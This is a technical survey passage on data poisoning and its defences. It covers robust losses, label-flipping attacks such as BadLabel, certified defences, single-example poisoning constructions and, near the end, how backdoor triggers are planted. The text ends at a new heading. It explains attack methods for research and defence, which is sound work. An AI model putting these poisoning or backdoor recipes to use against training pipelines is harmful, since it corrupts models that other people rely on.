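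The requirement on μ is very restrictive when there are many parameters. With squared loss, each example's loss curves only along its own input, with curvature L. If all inputs have the same length, the curvatures of the average loss add up to L across the d parameter directions, so μ is at most L/d. For q = 1/2, the theorem then covers models with at most 2 parameters if k = 10s, and at most 34 if k = 100s.

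For smaller samples, Haddock and colleagues prove convergence to within an error floor if the chance π of updating on a corrupted example is low enough. Even with the best step size, π/(1 − π) must be below μ/L, where μ is now the average curvature of the clean steps. If L is 100 times μ, π must be below about 1%. As in the condition of Shah and colleagues, the method tolerates less corruption when curvature is uneven, though here the reduction is in proportion to μ/L.

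*Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise* (2026) applies a similar filter to linear equations that arrive one after another. Its bounds assume that equations are corrupted at random, but they hold for any wrong values an adversary puts in those equations. They do not cover an attacker who also chooses which equations to corrupt.

### Adapting the cut-off during training

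The threshold between normal and suspicious losses changes as the model learns. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues adjust it automatically in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025). They replace each example's loss Fᵢ(w) with ρ(Fᵢ(w)), where ρ has slope 1 at zero and flattens for large losses. By the chain rule, SGD then multiplies each example's gradient by the weight ρ′(Fᵢ(w)), which lies between 0 and 1.

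Many robust losses have this form. Applying the function (1 − e^(−qr))/q to cross-entropy produces generalised cross-entropy, which gives each example the weight p^q. The truncated function min(r, c) gives weight 1 to examples with losses below c and weight 0 to the rest. Every few steps, Talak and colleagues reset c so that the average weight equals a chosen number ζ, roughly the expected share of clean examples. For the truncated function, this means training on the fraction ζ of examples with the lowest losses. This method requires a guess at how much of the data is clean, but removes the need to tune c.

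The analysis assumes that the clean losses satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is weaker than strong convexity. Both plain SGD and the new method converge if training stays in a region where the errors in the outliers' gradients are small enough on average. The new method multiplies each error by the example's weight before averaging, so its region is larger.

As stated, the theorem also implies that plain SGD can get arbitrarily close to the lowest clean loss if the step size is small enough. That can be true when the outliers' errors average to zero, but it isn't true for arbitrary outliers. For example, if 90% of examples have the loss w²/2 and 10% have (w + 1)²/2, SGD with small steps settles near w = −0.1 instead of 0. Truncation solves this example because, near w = −0.1, the outliers have a loss of about 0.4 and the clean examples about 0.005, so a cut-off at ζ = 0.9 removes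 exactly the outliers.

Talak and colleagues could not find an explicit formula relating convergence to the fraction of outliers, so their theory does not establish how much corruption is too much. In a test on reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from photographs, their method recovered the images after they corrupted 80% of the training pixels.

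## Labels flipped by an attacker

Robust losses and low-loss selection work when the model fits wrong labels worse than correct ones. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can make the model fit the wrong labels better. The theorem that symmetric losses tolerate label noise does not cover this case, because it assumes that every input is equally likely to have a wrong label.

An attacker sets the chance of a label flip to 1 at some inputs and 0 at all others. Under a symmetric two-class loss, untouched inputs keep a weight of 1 in the risk and flipped ones have a weight of −1, so misclassifying a flipped input lowers the training loss. If untouched examples with similar inputs outnumber the flipped ones, fitting the flipped labels still raises the total training loss. The damage therefore depends on which labels the attacker flips.

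### The same flips, scattered and concentrated

Suppose a binary classification task has 1,000 training examples in ten groups of 100. All examples in a group have the same input and true class, and the model can choose its prediction for each group separately. An attacker flips 60 labels. If the attacker spreads the flips evenly, each group has 6 wrong labels, but if all 60 are in one group, they outnumber its 40 correct labels. The table gives the predicted probability of the correct class that minimises the average loss in an affected group.

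| Loss | 6 of 100 labels wrong | 60 of 100 labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94% | 40% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, exponent 0.7 | 99.99% | 21% |
| Mean absolute error | 100% | 0% |

The scattered flips cause no errors under any of these losses. The concentrated flips make the model misclassify a whole group, a tenth of the data, and the robust losses make it more confident in the wrong class than cross-entropy does. The robust losses give less weight to the minority labels at an input, and in the attacked group those are the correct ones.

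The limit εX/λ on the parameter shift under regularised logistic loss still holds, but it does not limit how many predictions change.

### Attacks on support vector machines

Early research on label-flipping attacks targeted support vector machines, which combine a Lipschitz loss with a strongly convex regulariser. Even so, a few well-chosen flips can still do a lot of damage. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues searched for the flips that most increase the error on separate data. A year later, Xiao and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem with a limit on the number of flips.

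*Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) describes several label-flipping attacks. One searches for the flips that create the largest difference in risk between classifiers trained with and without them. A variant instead measures how far the flips tilt the decision boundary. Simpler attacks flip the labels of the points farthest from the boundary or nearest to it. All of these attacks assume the attacker knows the training data and the classifier's settings, which is a worst case for the defender.

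*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an attack that chooses flips one at a time, because searching every possible set of flips is infeasible. At each step, the attack retrains the classifier once for each label it could flip next and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on validation data. Flipping 20 of 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs.

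In experiments on linear classifiers trained by SGD with hinge loss on 100 examples, an attacker who flipped 20% of the labels raised the test error to 2.8 times its clean level on a breast cancer dataset, 4.5 times on a spam dataset, and 6 times on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Each label matters more in a training set this small than in one with thousands of examples.

Biggio and colleagues also proposed a defence in 2011, but it assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability. It replaces the products of labels in the training problem with their expected values under that assumption. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) tested this defence on IMDB film reviews after flipping the labels of the 40% of reviews that most influenced a trained model. It reached 85.2% accuracy, while a support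 vector machine with no defence reached 85.8%.

Researchers disagree about which labels an attacker should flip. Paudice and colleagues expect aggressive attacks to choose points far from the boundary, which keep their full influence under hinge loss. Bal and colleagues argue that flipped labels far from the boundary are easy to detect, and that an attacker does more damage by flipping the labels of support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary.

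The damage also depends on the type of model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7 points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point.

### BadLabel: chosen flips against deep networks

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) extend label flipping to deep networks with many classes. They train a network on the correct labels for 120 epochs and keep a score for each class of each image, starting at 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. After each epoch, they lower each score in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, and then rescale the scores. A class that is assigned a very low probability throughout training ends up with the lowest score.

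To flip 40% of the labels, the attacker ranks the images by their lowest class score, takes the bottom 40%, and relabels each image with the class that has that score. In a small synthetic example, the flipped points lie far from the class boundaries and form clusters, much like the concentrated flips in the ten-group example.

Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on these labels with cross-entropy and with 11 methods designed for noisy labels. The table shows test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs, for cross-entropy, six of those methods, and their own defence. "Random" means symmetric noise.

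| Method | Approach | 20% random | 20% BadLabel | 40% random | 40% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Fits every label | 82.6 | 75.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 |
| Peer loss | Subtracts the loss on randomly mismatched inputs and labels | 90.7 | 74.0 | 86.9 | 53.7 |
| Early-learning regularisation | Keeps predictions close to earlier ones | 89.4 | 81.9 | 87.8 | 56.5 |
| Co-teaching | Two networks pick low-loss examples for each other | 89.0 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 55.5 |
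| DivideMix | Drops high-loss labels but keeps the images | 96.0 | 82.1 | 94.7 | 57.7 |
| ProMix | Selects labels that are probably correct | 97.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 | 44.1 |
| RoG | Fits a separate classifier to the network's features | 87.5 | 85.9 | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| Robust DivideMix | Zhang and colleagues' defence | 95.3 | 91.8 | 94.7 | 86.0 |

At 40% noise, BadLabel removes almost all the benefit of most methods. Early-learning regularisation beats cross-entropy by 23 points under random flips but by less than one point under BadLabel. Peer loss goes from 22 points ahead of cross-entropy to two points behind. Only two of the 11 methods beat cross-entropy by more than two points under BadLabel.

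At 20% noise, seven of the 11 methods still beat cross-entropy by at least four points, and ProMix scores less than three points below its result with random flips. But ProMix is the worst of the 11 at 40%, so good results at a low noise rate do not predict how a method will perform at a higher one.

These methods fail because the network learns the wrong labels first, the reverse of what happens under random noise. With 40% BadLabel noise, the wrong labels already had lower losses than the correct ones at epoch 5, and later the two became nearly indistinguishable. A method that treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label then discards correct labels. Stopping early also helps much less. With cross-entropy, the best epoch beats the last ten by 15 points under 40% random flips, but by only 3 under BadLabel.

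The attacker needs a lot of control over the data, since 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels is 20,000 labels. But Zhang and colleagues designed the flips against a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and used the same flipped labels to test every method, so an attacker who knew the defence could probably do more damage.

### A defence built for BadLabel

Zhang and colleagues based their defence on DivideMix, which separates examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group and keeps only the labels in the first. This separation fails under BadLabel, but they found that after a few epochs of training, a small adversarial change to the labels raised the losses of wrong labels above those of correct ones. The network had fitted the wrong labels better, though its fit to them was more sensitive to such changes.

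Robust DivideMix makes its initial split using the losses after this change. It later returns to the ordinary losses and updates the split only when the two groups separate clearly. At 40% BadLabel noise, this raises accuracy from 57.7% to 86.0%.

Despite this improvement, Robust DivideMix is less accurate than the original DivideMix under some other kinds of noise. It reaches 84.0% at 40% class-conditional noise, compared with 93.5% for the original, and 61.0% at 80% symmetric noise, compared with 81.6%. The two are about equally accurate on human labelling errors in CIFAR-10.

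On CIFAR-100, RoG does better than Robust DivideMix at moderate noise rates. RoG trains a network as usual, then discards its final layer and fits a simple statistical model of each class to the remaining features, using estimates that resist outliers. With 40% BadLabel noise, it reaches 58.6% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for Robust DivideMix and 34.9% for cross-entropy. At 60% noise, RoG falls to 25.7%, while Robust DivideMix reaches 35.9%.

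### Losses that these tests leave out

The 11 methods do not include generalised cross-entropy, the mean absolute error or symmetric cross-entropy. Newer comparisons of robust losses don't test them against flips chosen by an attacker either. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) flips the labels of randomly selected images. *rSDNet* (2026) also replaces labels at random, and reports that generalised cross-entropy keeps accuracy on MNIST above 95% when half of the labels are wrong. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also test class-conditional noise and human errors, but not an attacker's flips. Bal and colleagues tested chosen flips in 2025, but on support vector machines and standard neural networks.

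Generalised cross-entropy would probably do little against BadLabel when 40% of the labels are flipped. The loss gives less weight to examples that the network fits badly, and early in training BadLabel makes the network fit correct labels worse than wrong ones. A low exponent, which keeps the loss close to cross-entropy, might therefore do less harm than a high one. This needs to be tested by experiment, because the outcome depends on how quickly the network fits the correct and the wrong labels.

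### Relabelling by neighbours

A defender can try to repair the labels before training instead of changing the loss. Paudice and colleagues find the k nearest neighbours of each training example. They give the example the most common label among these neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a set threshold. They choose k using a small set of trusted examples.

Relabelling examples to match the majority of their nearest neighbours easily repairs scattered flips. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random and an example's ten nearest neighbours all share its true class, more than half of them have wrong labels only 0.6% of the time. In Paudice and colleagues' experiments, relabelling also worked against flips chosen by an attacker. With 20% of the labels flipped, it brought the error back to about its level with clean labels on the breast cancer and spam datasets, and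 close to that level on the digits. Without an attack, it slightly increased the error because it changed some correct labels.

Relabelling by majority adds errors when an attacker has flipped most of the labels in a group. In the group with 60 wrong labels out of 100, it would change the 40 correct labels and make the whole group wrong. Something similar may have happened in Bal and colleagues' tests on film reviews. The table gives the final test accuracies (%) of their support vector machines.

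| Flipped labels | No defence | Relabelling by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| 25% | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| 30% | 87.9 | 83.2 |
| 40% | 85.8 | 70.6 |

With 40% of labels flipped, relabelling lowered the score by 15 points, even though Bal and colleagues had adjusted its settings to the share of flipped labels. Relabelling may also have done badly because each review had 768 features, and distances between neighbours often become less informative in so many dimensions.

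Bal and colleagues' own defence flips some labels during training to prepare the classifier for an attack. In each round, it finds the examples that most influence the current boundary, flips the labels of a random selection of them, and takes a gradient step on the altered data. On the reviews with 40% flipped labels, it reached 86.4%, only about half a point higher than with no defence. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset with 25% flipped labels, the gain was 5 points.

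The choice of classifier made a larger difference than the defence. RoBERTa, a language model that Bal and colleagues fine-tuned on the reviews, reached 77.2% with 40% of the labels flipped, about 9 points below the undefended support vector machine. However, the support vector machines used features from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so this comparison favours them if that RoBERTa was fine-tuned on clean labels.

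### Certificates for individual predictions

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) certify, for each prediction, a number r such that flipping any r or fewer training labels cannot change the prediction. Experiments cannot give this guarantee, because a better attack than those tested may exist.

Randomised smoothing adds label noise of its own. In principle, it flips every training label independently with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats this for all possible random flips. The smoothed prediction is the class that gets the most votes from these classifiers. If an attacker changes a few labels beforehand, the added noise partly hides the change, so the vote shares can move only by a limited amount.

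If the winning class has a share p of the votes, the prediction cannot change as long as

r ≤ log(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

A vote share of 99% certifies 19 flips when q = 0.4 but none when q = 0.1. But more noise makes the classifiers less accurate and the votes closer, so the best q depends on the data. A more exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share.

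Training a classifier for every possible set of flips would be impossible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least squares with a regulariser on fixed features. With labels of 0 and 1, the score of a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

score = Σ cᵢyᵢ,

and the classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights cᵢ depend on the inputs and on λ, but not on the labels. This makes it possible to bound the vote share directly, without training a single extra classifier.

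We can also use the weighted sum to measure how vulnerable the classifier is without smoothing. Flipping label i changes the score by |cᵢ|, so we can find the fewest flips that reverse the prediction by adding up the largest changes toward the other class until the score crosses the threshold. If the score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and no weight exceeds 0.01 in size, an attacker needs at least 30 flips.

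In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the regulariser substantially increased the share of test images with a certified correct prediction, but moderately reduced ordinary accuracy. Strictly, the certificate requires a λ that the attacker cannot influence, but Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that uses the residuals of a fit to the training labels. An attacker who flips labels changes those residuals, which weakens the guarantee.

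One test of the method used 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Without a defence, an attacker could change more than 99% of the test predictions, each with at most 23 flips, or 1.3% of the training labels. With smoothing, 81.3% of the test images had correct predictions that no choice of 23 flips could change.

On CIFAR-10, half of the test images had correct predictions that were certified not to change under 175 label flips. Certified accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing for up to 427 flips, which is less than 1% of the 50,000 training labels and far fewer than the 20,000 that BadLabel flips. But the certificates cover an attacker who picks a different set of flips for each test image, while BadLabel uses one set for all of them.

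Rosenfeld and colleagues took their features from networks trained on other classes or from methods that use no labels, so the attacker's labels could not affect the features.

### When plain averaging beats robust aggregation

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that when many workers train a shared model, discarding unusual gradients to exclude poisoned workers can do more harm than good. The poisoned workers in this paper compute gradients correctly, but on wrong labels.

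Let δ be the fraction of poisoned workers, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. Plain averaging gives the poisoned workers a total weight of δ, so the overall average differs from the honest average by at most δA. If the objective is strongly convex, the step-by-step bound with B = δA implies that the parameters stay within about δA/μ of the honest minimiser, apart from sampling noise.

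This argument works because a wrong label can change a gradient by only a limited amount, whereas a Byzantine worker can send a gradient of any size. In softmax regression, the multi-class form of logistic regression, an example's gradient is at most twice as long as its input, whatever its label.

Robust aggregation depends instead on how much honest workers differ from one another. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. When each worker has only one class of data, every honest gradient looks unusual, and discarding unusual gradients can remove a whole class from training. A and ξ are then of similar size, and Peng and colleagues prove that under this condition plain averaging is optimal, up to constants, among methods that cannot identify the poisoned workers. It leaves an average squared gradient length of order δ²ξ². The corresponding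 bound for centred clipping, which shortens gradients far from a reference point, is of order δξ², ten times as large when δ is 0.1.

Peng and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with ten workers, one of them poisoned, and varied how unevenly the classes were spread. The poisoned worker relabeled each digit b as 9 − b. The table gives test accuracy (%). FABA discards extreme gradients, the trimmed mean discards extreme entries within gradients, and LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

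| Classes across workers | Poisoned worker's labels | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | All flipped | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | All flipped | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven | None flipped | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Very uneven | All flipped | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

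Plain averaging is the most accurate method when the classes are very unevenly spread, but with a moderately uneven spread it is 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. Robust aggregation can also lower accuracy, most clearly in the third row. With no flipped labels, the trimmed mean is more than 14 points less accurate than the plain mean because it discards information from honest workers. The paper's title is therefore true only under certain conditions, and a trainer needs to know how much the workers' data differ before choosing an aggregation method.

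Without a central server, the network's layout can also affect the error. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which each worker combines its model only with those of its neighbours. The error of robust aggregation depends on the largest share of poisoned workers in any honest worker's neighbourhood, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends on their share in the whole network. If an honest worker's only neighbour is poisoned, half of its neighbourhood is poisoned, counting itself, even if 99% of all workers are honest.

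If two groups of honest workers communicate only through a poisoned one, a rule that rejects its messages also stops each group from learning about the other's data. A weighted mean lets that information through, but the wrong labels then do limited damage.

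## Attackers who also choose the inputs

An example's gradient is the slope of the loss times the input, so wrong labels on unaltered inputs do limited damage. An attacker who also chooses the input can make up for a small slope with a long input. Even if the slope never exceeds 1, one input of length 10,000 can contribute as much to the gradient as 10,000 inputs of length 1.

### One example can decide the result

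Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, shows that in linear regression without a defence, a single added example can make any parameter vector optimal. Let v be the vector the attacker wants, and let S be the sum of the honest examples' gradients at v. With the loss ½(w·x − y)², the attacker adds the example

x = −S, y = v·x − 1.

At v, this example has an error of 1, so its gradient is x, which cancels S. The total gradient at v is then zero, and because the objective is convex, v minimises it.

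Suppose 1,000 honest examples all have x = 1 and y = 2, so the right parameter is 2, and the attacker wants −5. If the loss is half the squared error, the honest gradients at −5 add up to −7,000, and adding one example with x = 7,000 and y = −35,001 makes −5 the minimiser. Switching to the absolute error, whose slope with respect to the prediction never exceeds 1, does not prevent the attack. For any target parameter v, the attacker can add an example with a large input x = S and the label v·S. The parameter v fits this example exactly, and the kink in the loss at zero error keeps the minimiser at v.

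Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but there it holds only for the direction of v, not its length. The logistic loss at margin z has a slope of size 1/(1 + e^z), and z times this slope never exceeds 0.28. Lengthening v slightly raises the honest examples' total loss at the rate v·S. One added example can offset a rate of at most 0.28, so it can hold the parameters at v only if v·S is at most 0.28. Any v meets this condition once it is short enough, and shortening v doesn't change any predicted class.

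In the earlier one-parameter example with λ = 0.1, the clean minimiser was 1.63. If the training set has 1,000 honest examples and an attacker adds one with input 10,000 and label −1, the minimiser moves to about −0.0003. The model then misclassifies every honest example, although it gives each class a probability of almost exactly 50% on those examples.

Bounding the inputs, for example to a fixed range of pixel values, or clipping each example's gradient rules out this attack. The attacker then needs more examples, but can still choose the direction of each example's gradient.

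### Clipped and median gradients in high dimensions

Hoang's main theorem concerns two robust replacements for the average gradient. One averages the gradients after clipping each of them. The other takes their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D parameters, the attacker can make any target a resting point of training, where the robust gradient is zero, if

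D ≥ 169 (H/P)².

For the geometric median, the poisoned examples only need to have zero gradient at the target. In linear regression, the attacker can draw inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and label them with the target's predictions. The median gradient at the target is then zero as long as the honest gradients, each scaled to length 1, add up to a vector of length at most P. In high dimensions these gradients are nearly perpendicular and mostly cancel. The proof shows that their sum has length at most about 13H/√D, which is no more than P once D reaches the threshold.

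If about 1% of the examples are poisoned, the threshold is 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure when trained on web data.

The theorem applies much more narrowly than this conclusion suggests. It assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, which is rarely true of real data, and that there is no regulariser. It also requires D ≥ 1,024 and H ≥ 6,272 D ln D, which is about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters. Hoang's variant for smaller datasets still needs about 76 billion at 1% poison. For clipped gradients in logistic regression, the proof relies on the result for a single example, so the target again has to be short.

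Training also does not necessarily end at a given resting point. In linear regression without noise, every honest gradient is zero at the true parameters, so the true parameters are a resting point under the geometric median too. The theorem does not determine which of the two resting points gradient descent reaches.

Hoang's experiments with two other robust averages, the median of each coordinate and a mean that discards each coordinate's extreme values, suggest that the danger extends beyond the theorem's conditions. When linear regression used the second average, two poisoned examples alongside 5,000 honest ones seriously harmed it. As the number of parameters grew, the error first fell and then rose, and the best number of parameters was smaller when there was more poison. Linear classifiers on random features of MNIST images showed the same pattern with at most 1% poison. However, the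 simulated attacker could send gradients of any size directly, so it had more power than someone who can only submit ordinary images.

Hoang estimates that label flips are √D times less harmful than examples with chosen inputs, where D is the number of parameters. At 1.7 million parameters, that is a factor of 1,300. Flips are weaker because an attacker who cannot write inputs has to use honest ones, which rarely point in the same direction when there are many parameters. Hoang argues against treating label flips as the standard test of a defence.

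Hoang argues informally that a regulariser can exclude target parameter vectors longer than 1/λ but has little effect on much shorter ones. This excludes few of the predictions an attacker might want, because the length of a linear classifier's parameter vector does not affect its predicted classes.

### Filtering inputs before training

Many defences remove unusual examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives a way to bound the damage from any attack that passes such a filter. The filter drops examples too far from the mean of their class, either in overall distance or along the line between the two class means. The attacker adds ε times as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones.

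For any parameter vector θ, let

U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × highest loss on any example the filter accepts.

Training minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's combined loss is at most U(θ), whatever the attacker adds. Losses are never negative, so the model's loss on the clean data is also at most U(θ). If some θ has a clean loss of 0.02 and no accepted example has a loss above 0.2, then 30% poison cannot raise the clean training loss above 0.08.

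To find a low U(θ), the algorithm alternates between finding the accepted example with the highest loss and adjusting θ to reduce that loss. The examples it finds form a strong attack, which shows how close the bound is to the real worst case.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested support vector machines that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST-1-7) and dogs from fish (Dogfish). They compared a filter that uses the true class means with one that estimates them from the poisoned data.

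| Test error with 30% poison | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| True means: certified limit | 7% | 10% |
| True means: worst attack tried | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| Estimated means: attack | 40% | 22% |

Only the second kind of filter is usable in practice, because nobody knows the true means. The attacker places examples to move the estimated means, which turns the line between them. The filter then accepts examples far outside the clean data's region. With up to 5% poison, the estimated means stayed accurate enough to certify that both datasets were safe.

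On IMDB film reviews, even a filter that used the true means gave little protection. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, so an attacker can vary the poisoned points widely without the filter removing them.

The certificates are approximate. They assume that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter removes few important clean examples. They also require a convex loss, because otherwise an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. The calculation needs the clean data, so a designer can use the certificates to compare defences on known datasets, but not to certify a dataset that may already contain poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) later presented stronger attacks, which often needed only a small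 fraction of poisoned data.

### Steering a convex learner to a chosen model

An attacker may want a particular model, such as one that misclassifies a certain group of people, rather than as many errors as possible. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that adds poisoned examples one at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the data so far and adds the example whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target model. This raises the current model's total loss more than the target's, which favors the target in the next round of training.

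They prove that this converges to any target model that some training data could produce. Strong convexity helps the attacker here. If the loss is Lipschitz and the regulariser is strongly convex, then after T poisoned examples the trained model's loss on any example exceeds the target's by at most a constant times log T/T. Comparing the target with any other model gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed, because together they must outweigh the target's extra loss on the clean data, and each can contribute only a limited amount.

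The table shows some of the results for undefended support vector machines. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict high or low income from census data, and the attack on it was meant to make the model label every member of one low-income group as high-income.

| Dataset | Aim | Poison used | Share of clean training set | Lower bound | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Misclassify one group | 1,866 | 12% | 1,667 | 0.5% on that group |
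| MNIST-1-7 | 10% error | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 | 90.2% |
| Dogfish | 10% error | 32 | 1.8% | 15 | 89.8% |

Before the attack, the model classified everyone in the Adult group correctly. The number of poisoned examples used on that group is close to the lower bound, so no attack could produce nearly the same model with far fewer. On the image datasets, a better attack might need noticeably fewer poisoned examples.

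### Why some datasets resist

MNIST-1-7 took more than 20 times as large a share of poison as Dogfish to reach a similar error. In 2023, Suya and colleagues traced such differences to three properties of the data: how far apart the classes are, how much each class varies, and how far the permitted inputs extend. They measured all three along the direction of the clean model's weights. For a convex loss that depends only on the margin, they also proved that

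error after poisoning ≤ clean loss of the clean model + ε × loss at a margin of −s,

where s is the range of scores that the clean model gives to permitted inputs. Well-separated classes with little variation make the first term small, and tight limits on the inputs make the second term small.

The next table gives their results for support vector machines with 3% poison. Filtered Enron is the Enron spam dataset without the examples nearest the decision boundary.

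| Dataset | Clean error | Increase from poison (points) | Separation ÷ variation | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Filtered Enron had the lowest clean error in the table and suffered the largest increase in error, so a low clean error does not mean a dataset is safe. The last two columns match the damage fairly well, but they cover only correctly classified test examples. This matters mainly for Adult, where the clean model already makes many mistakes. Apart from an exact analysis of a one-dimensional case with two bell-shaped classes, the evidence is a correlation across a few datasets.

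Average error on Adult rose only slightly, but some groups in the data may still be vulnerable. The attack from 2020 reversed almost every prediction for one group, although it poisoned four times as large a share of the data.

Filtering helped only slightly on the Enron data. Poison raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the distance filters of Steinhardt and colleagues, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them.

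### Searching for the worst inputs in logistic regression

These attacks may not be the worst possible, because finding the best poison is a hard optimisation problem with training nested inside it. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) use strong convexity to remove the nesting. Because regularised logistic regression has a single minimiser, they can replace the training step with the equations that set the gradient to zero. They then rewrite these equations so that the only non-convex parts left are products of two bounded variables, which a global solver can handle by repeatedly splitting the variables' ranges.

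The attacker in this paper chooses only inputs. Every feature must lie between 0 and 1, and the labels of the added examples alternate between the two classes. A fast local search for good inputs still did serious damage on most of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost with 5% poison (points) | With 20% poison (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam filtering) | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Banknote (counterfeit detection) | 13.2 | 28.7 |
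| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Smarket (stock market direction) | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Accuracy on Smarket fell little because the clean model was right only 51% of the time. On Spambase, accuracy hardly changed after the first 5%, but the total loss on the 1,380 clean training examples rose from about 908 to 998. The heavily poisoned model therefore had a higher loss than a model that always gives both classes a probability of 50%, which would have a loss of 957.

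The objective in these experiments was strongly convex, but the limit this puts on the parameter shift is far too loose to be useful. On Spambase, 5% poison is 69 examples, each with an input of length up to 7.6. Dividing their largest possible total pull by the curvature of 2 gives a limit of about 260, while Moreira Costa and colleagues show separately that the parameter vector is never longer than about 23.

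All 128 runs of the global search reached their one-hour limit without proving that an attack was optimal, so they did not establish how bad an attack can be. The new formulation gave tighter upper bounds on the worst-case clean training loss. These were between 4% and 78% above the loss from the best attack found, while the direct formulation left gaps of up to 227%.

Regression with real-valued labels presents a similar difficulty. According to Moreira Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues studied attacks on ridge regression (least squares with a regulariser) in 2025. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derived tighter limits on the variables, but could still find provably optimal attacks only for toy examples and used a heuristic for larger ones. In earlier work, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the trainer choose the regularisation strength λ again after the data was poisoned. The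 chosen λ grew with the amount of poison, which stabilised the model but pushed its parameters towards zero.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to behave normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph or a rare word in a text. The attacker usually adds the trigger to a few training examples and gives them the label they want the model to produce.

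Adding one feature to the one-parameter example shows how this works. Suppose the new feature is 0 in all honest data, and the attacker sets it to 10 as a trigger. The attacker's examples make up 1% of the training data, and each has the original input +1, the trigger and the label −1. With logistic loss and λ = 0.1, the weight on the original feature falls from 1.63 to 1.62, and the weight on the trigger feature becomes −0.26.

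The model still classifies every honest input correctly, and its confidence falls by less than half a percentage point. But when the trigger is present, an input of +1 gets a score of about −1.0 instead of 1.6, so the model always predicts −1. The parameter shift is only 0.26, smaller than the 0.39 shift from flipping 10% of the labels in the original example, which didn't change any predictions.

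The earlier limit on score changes, δX for a shift of length δ, still holds. But the trigger makes the input about ten times as long, so a shift of 0.26 is enough to reverse the prediction. A trainer who calculates X from clean inputs alone would wrongly conclude that no prediction can change. Clean test data do not reveal the problem either, because they never contain the trigger.

Attacks on deep networks can be just as hard to notice. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) optimise a faint trigger that exploits the sparse region between classes. They report that poisoning at most 0.01% of the training data made the attack succeed at least 90% of the time, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than half a percentage point. BadLabel, by contrast, flips tens of per cent of the labels and visibly lowers accuracy.

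### Robust losses against backdoors

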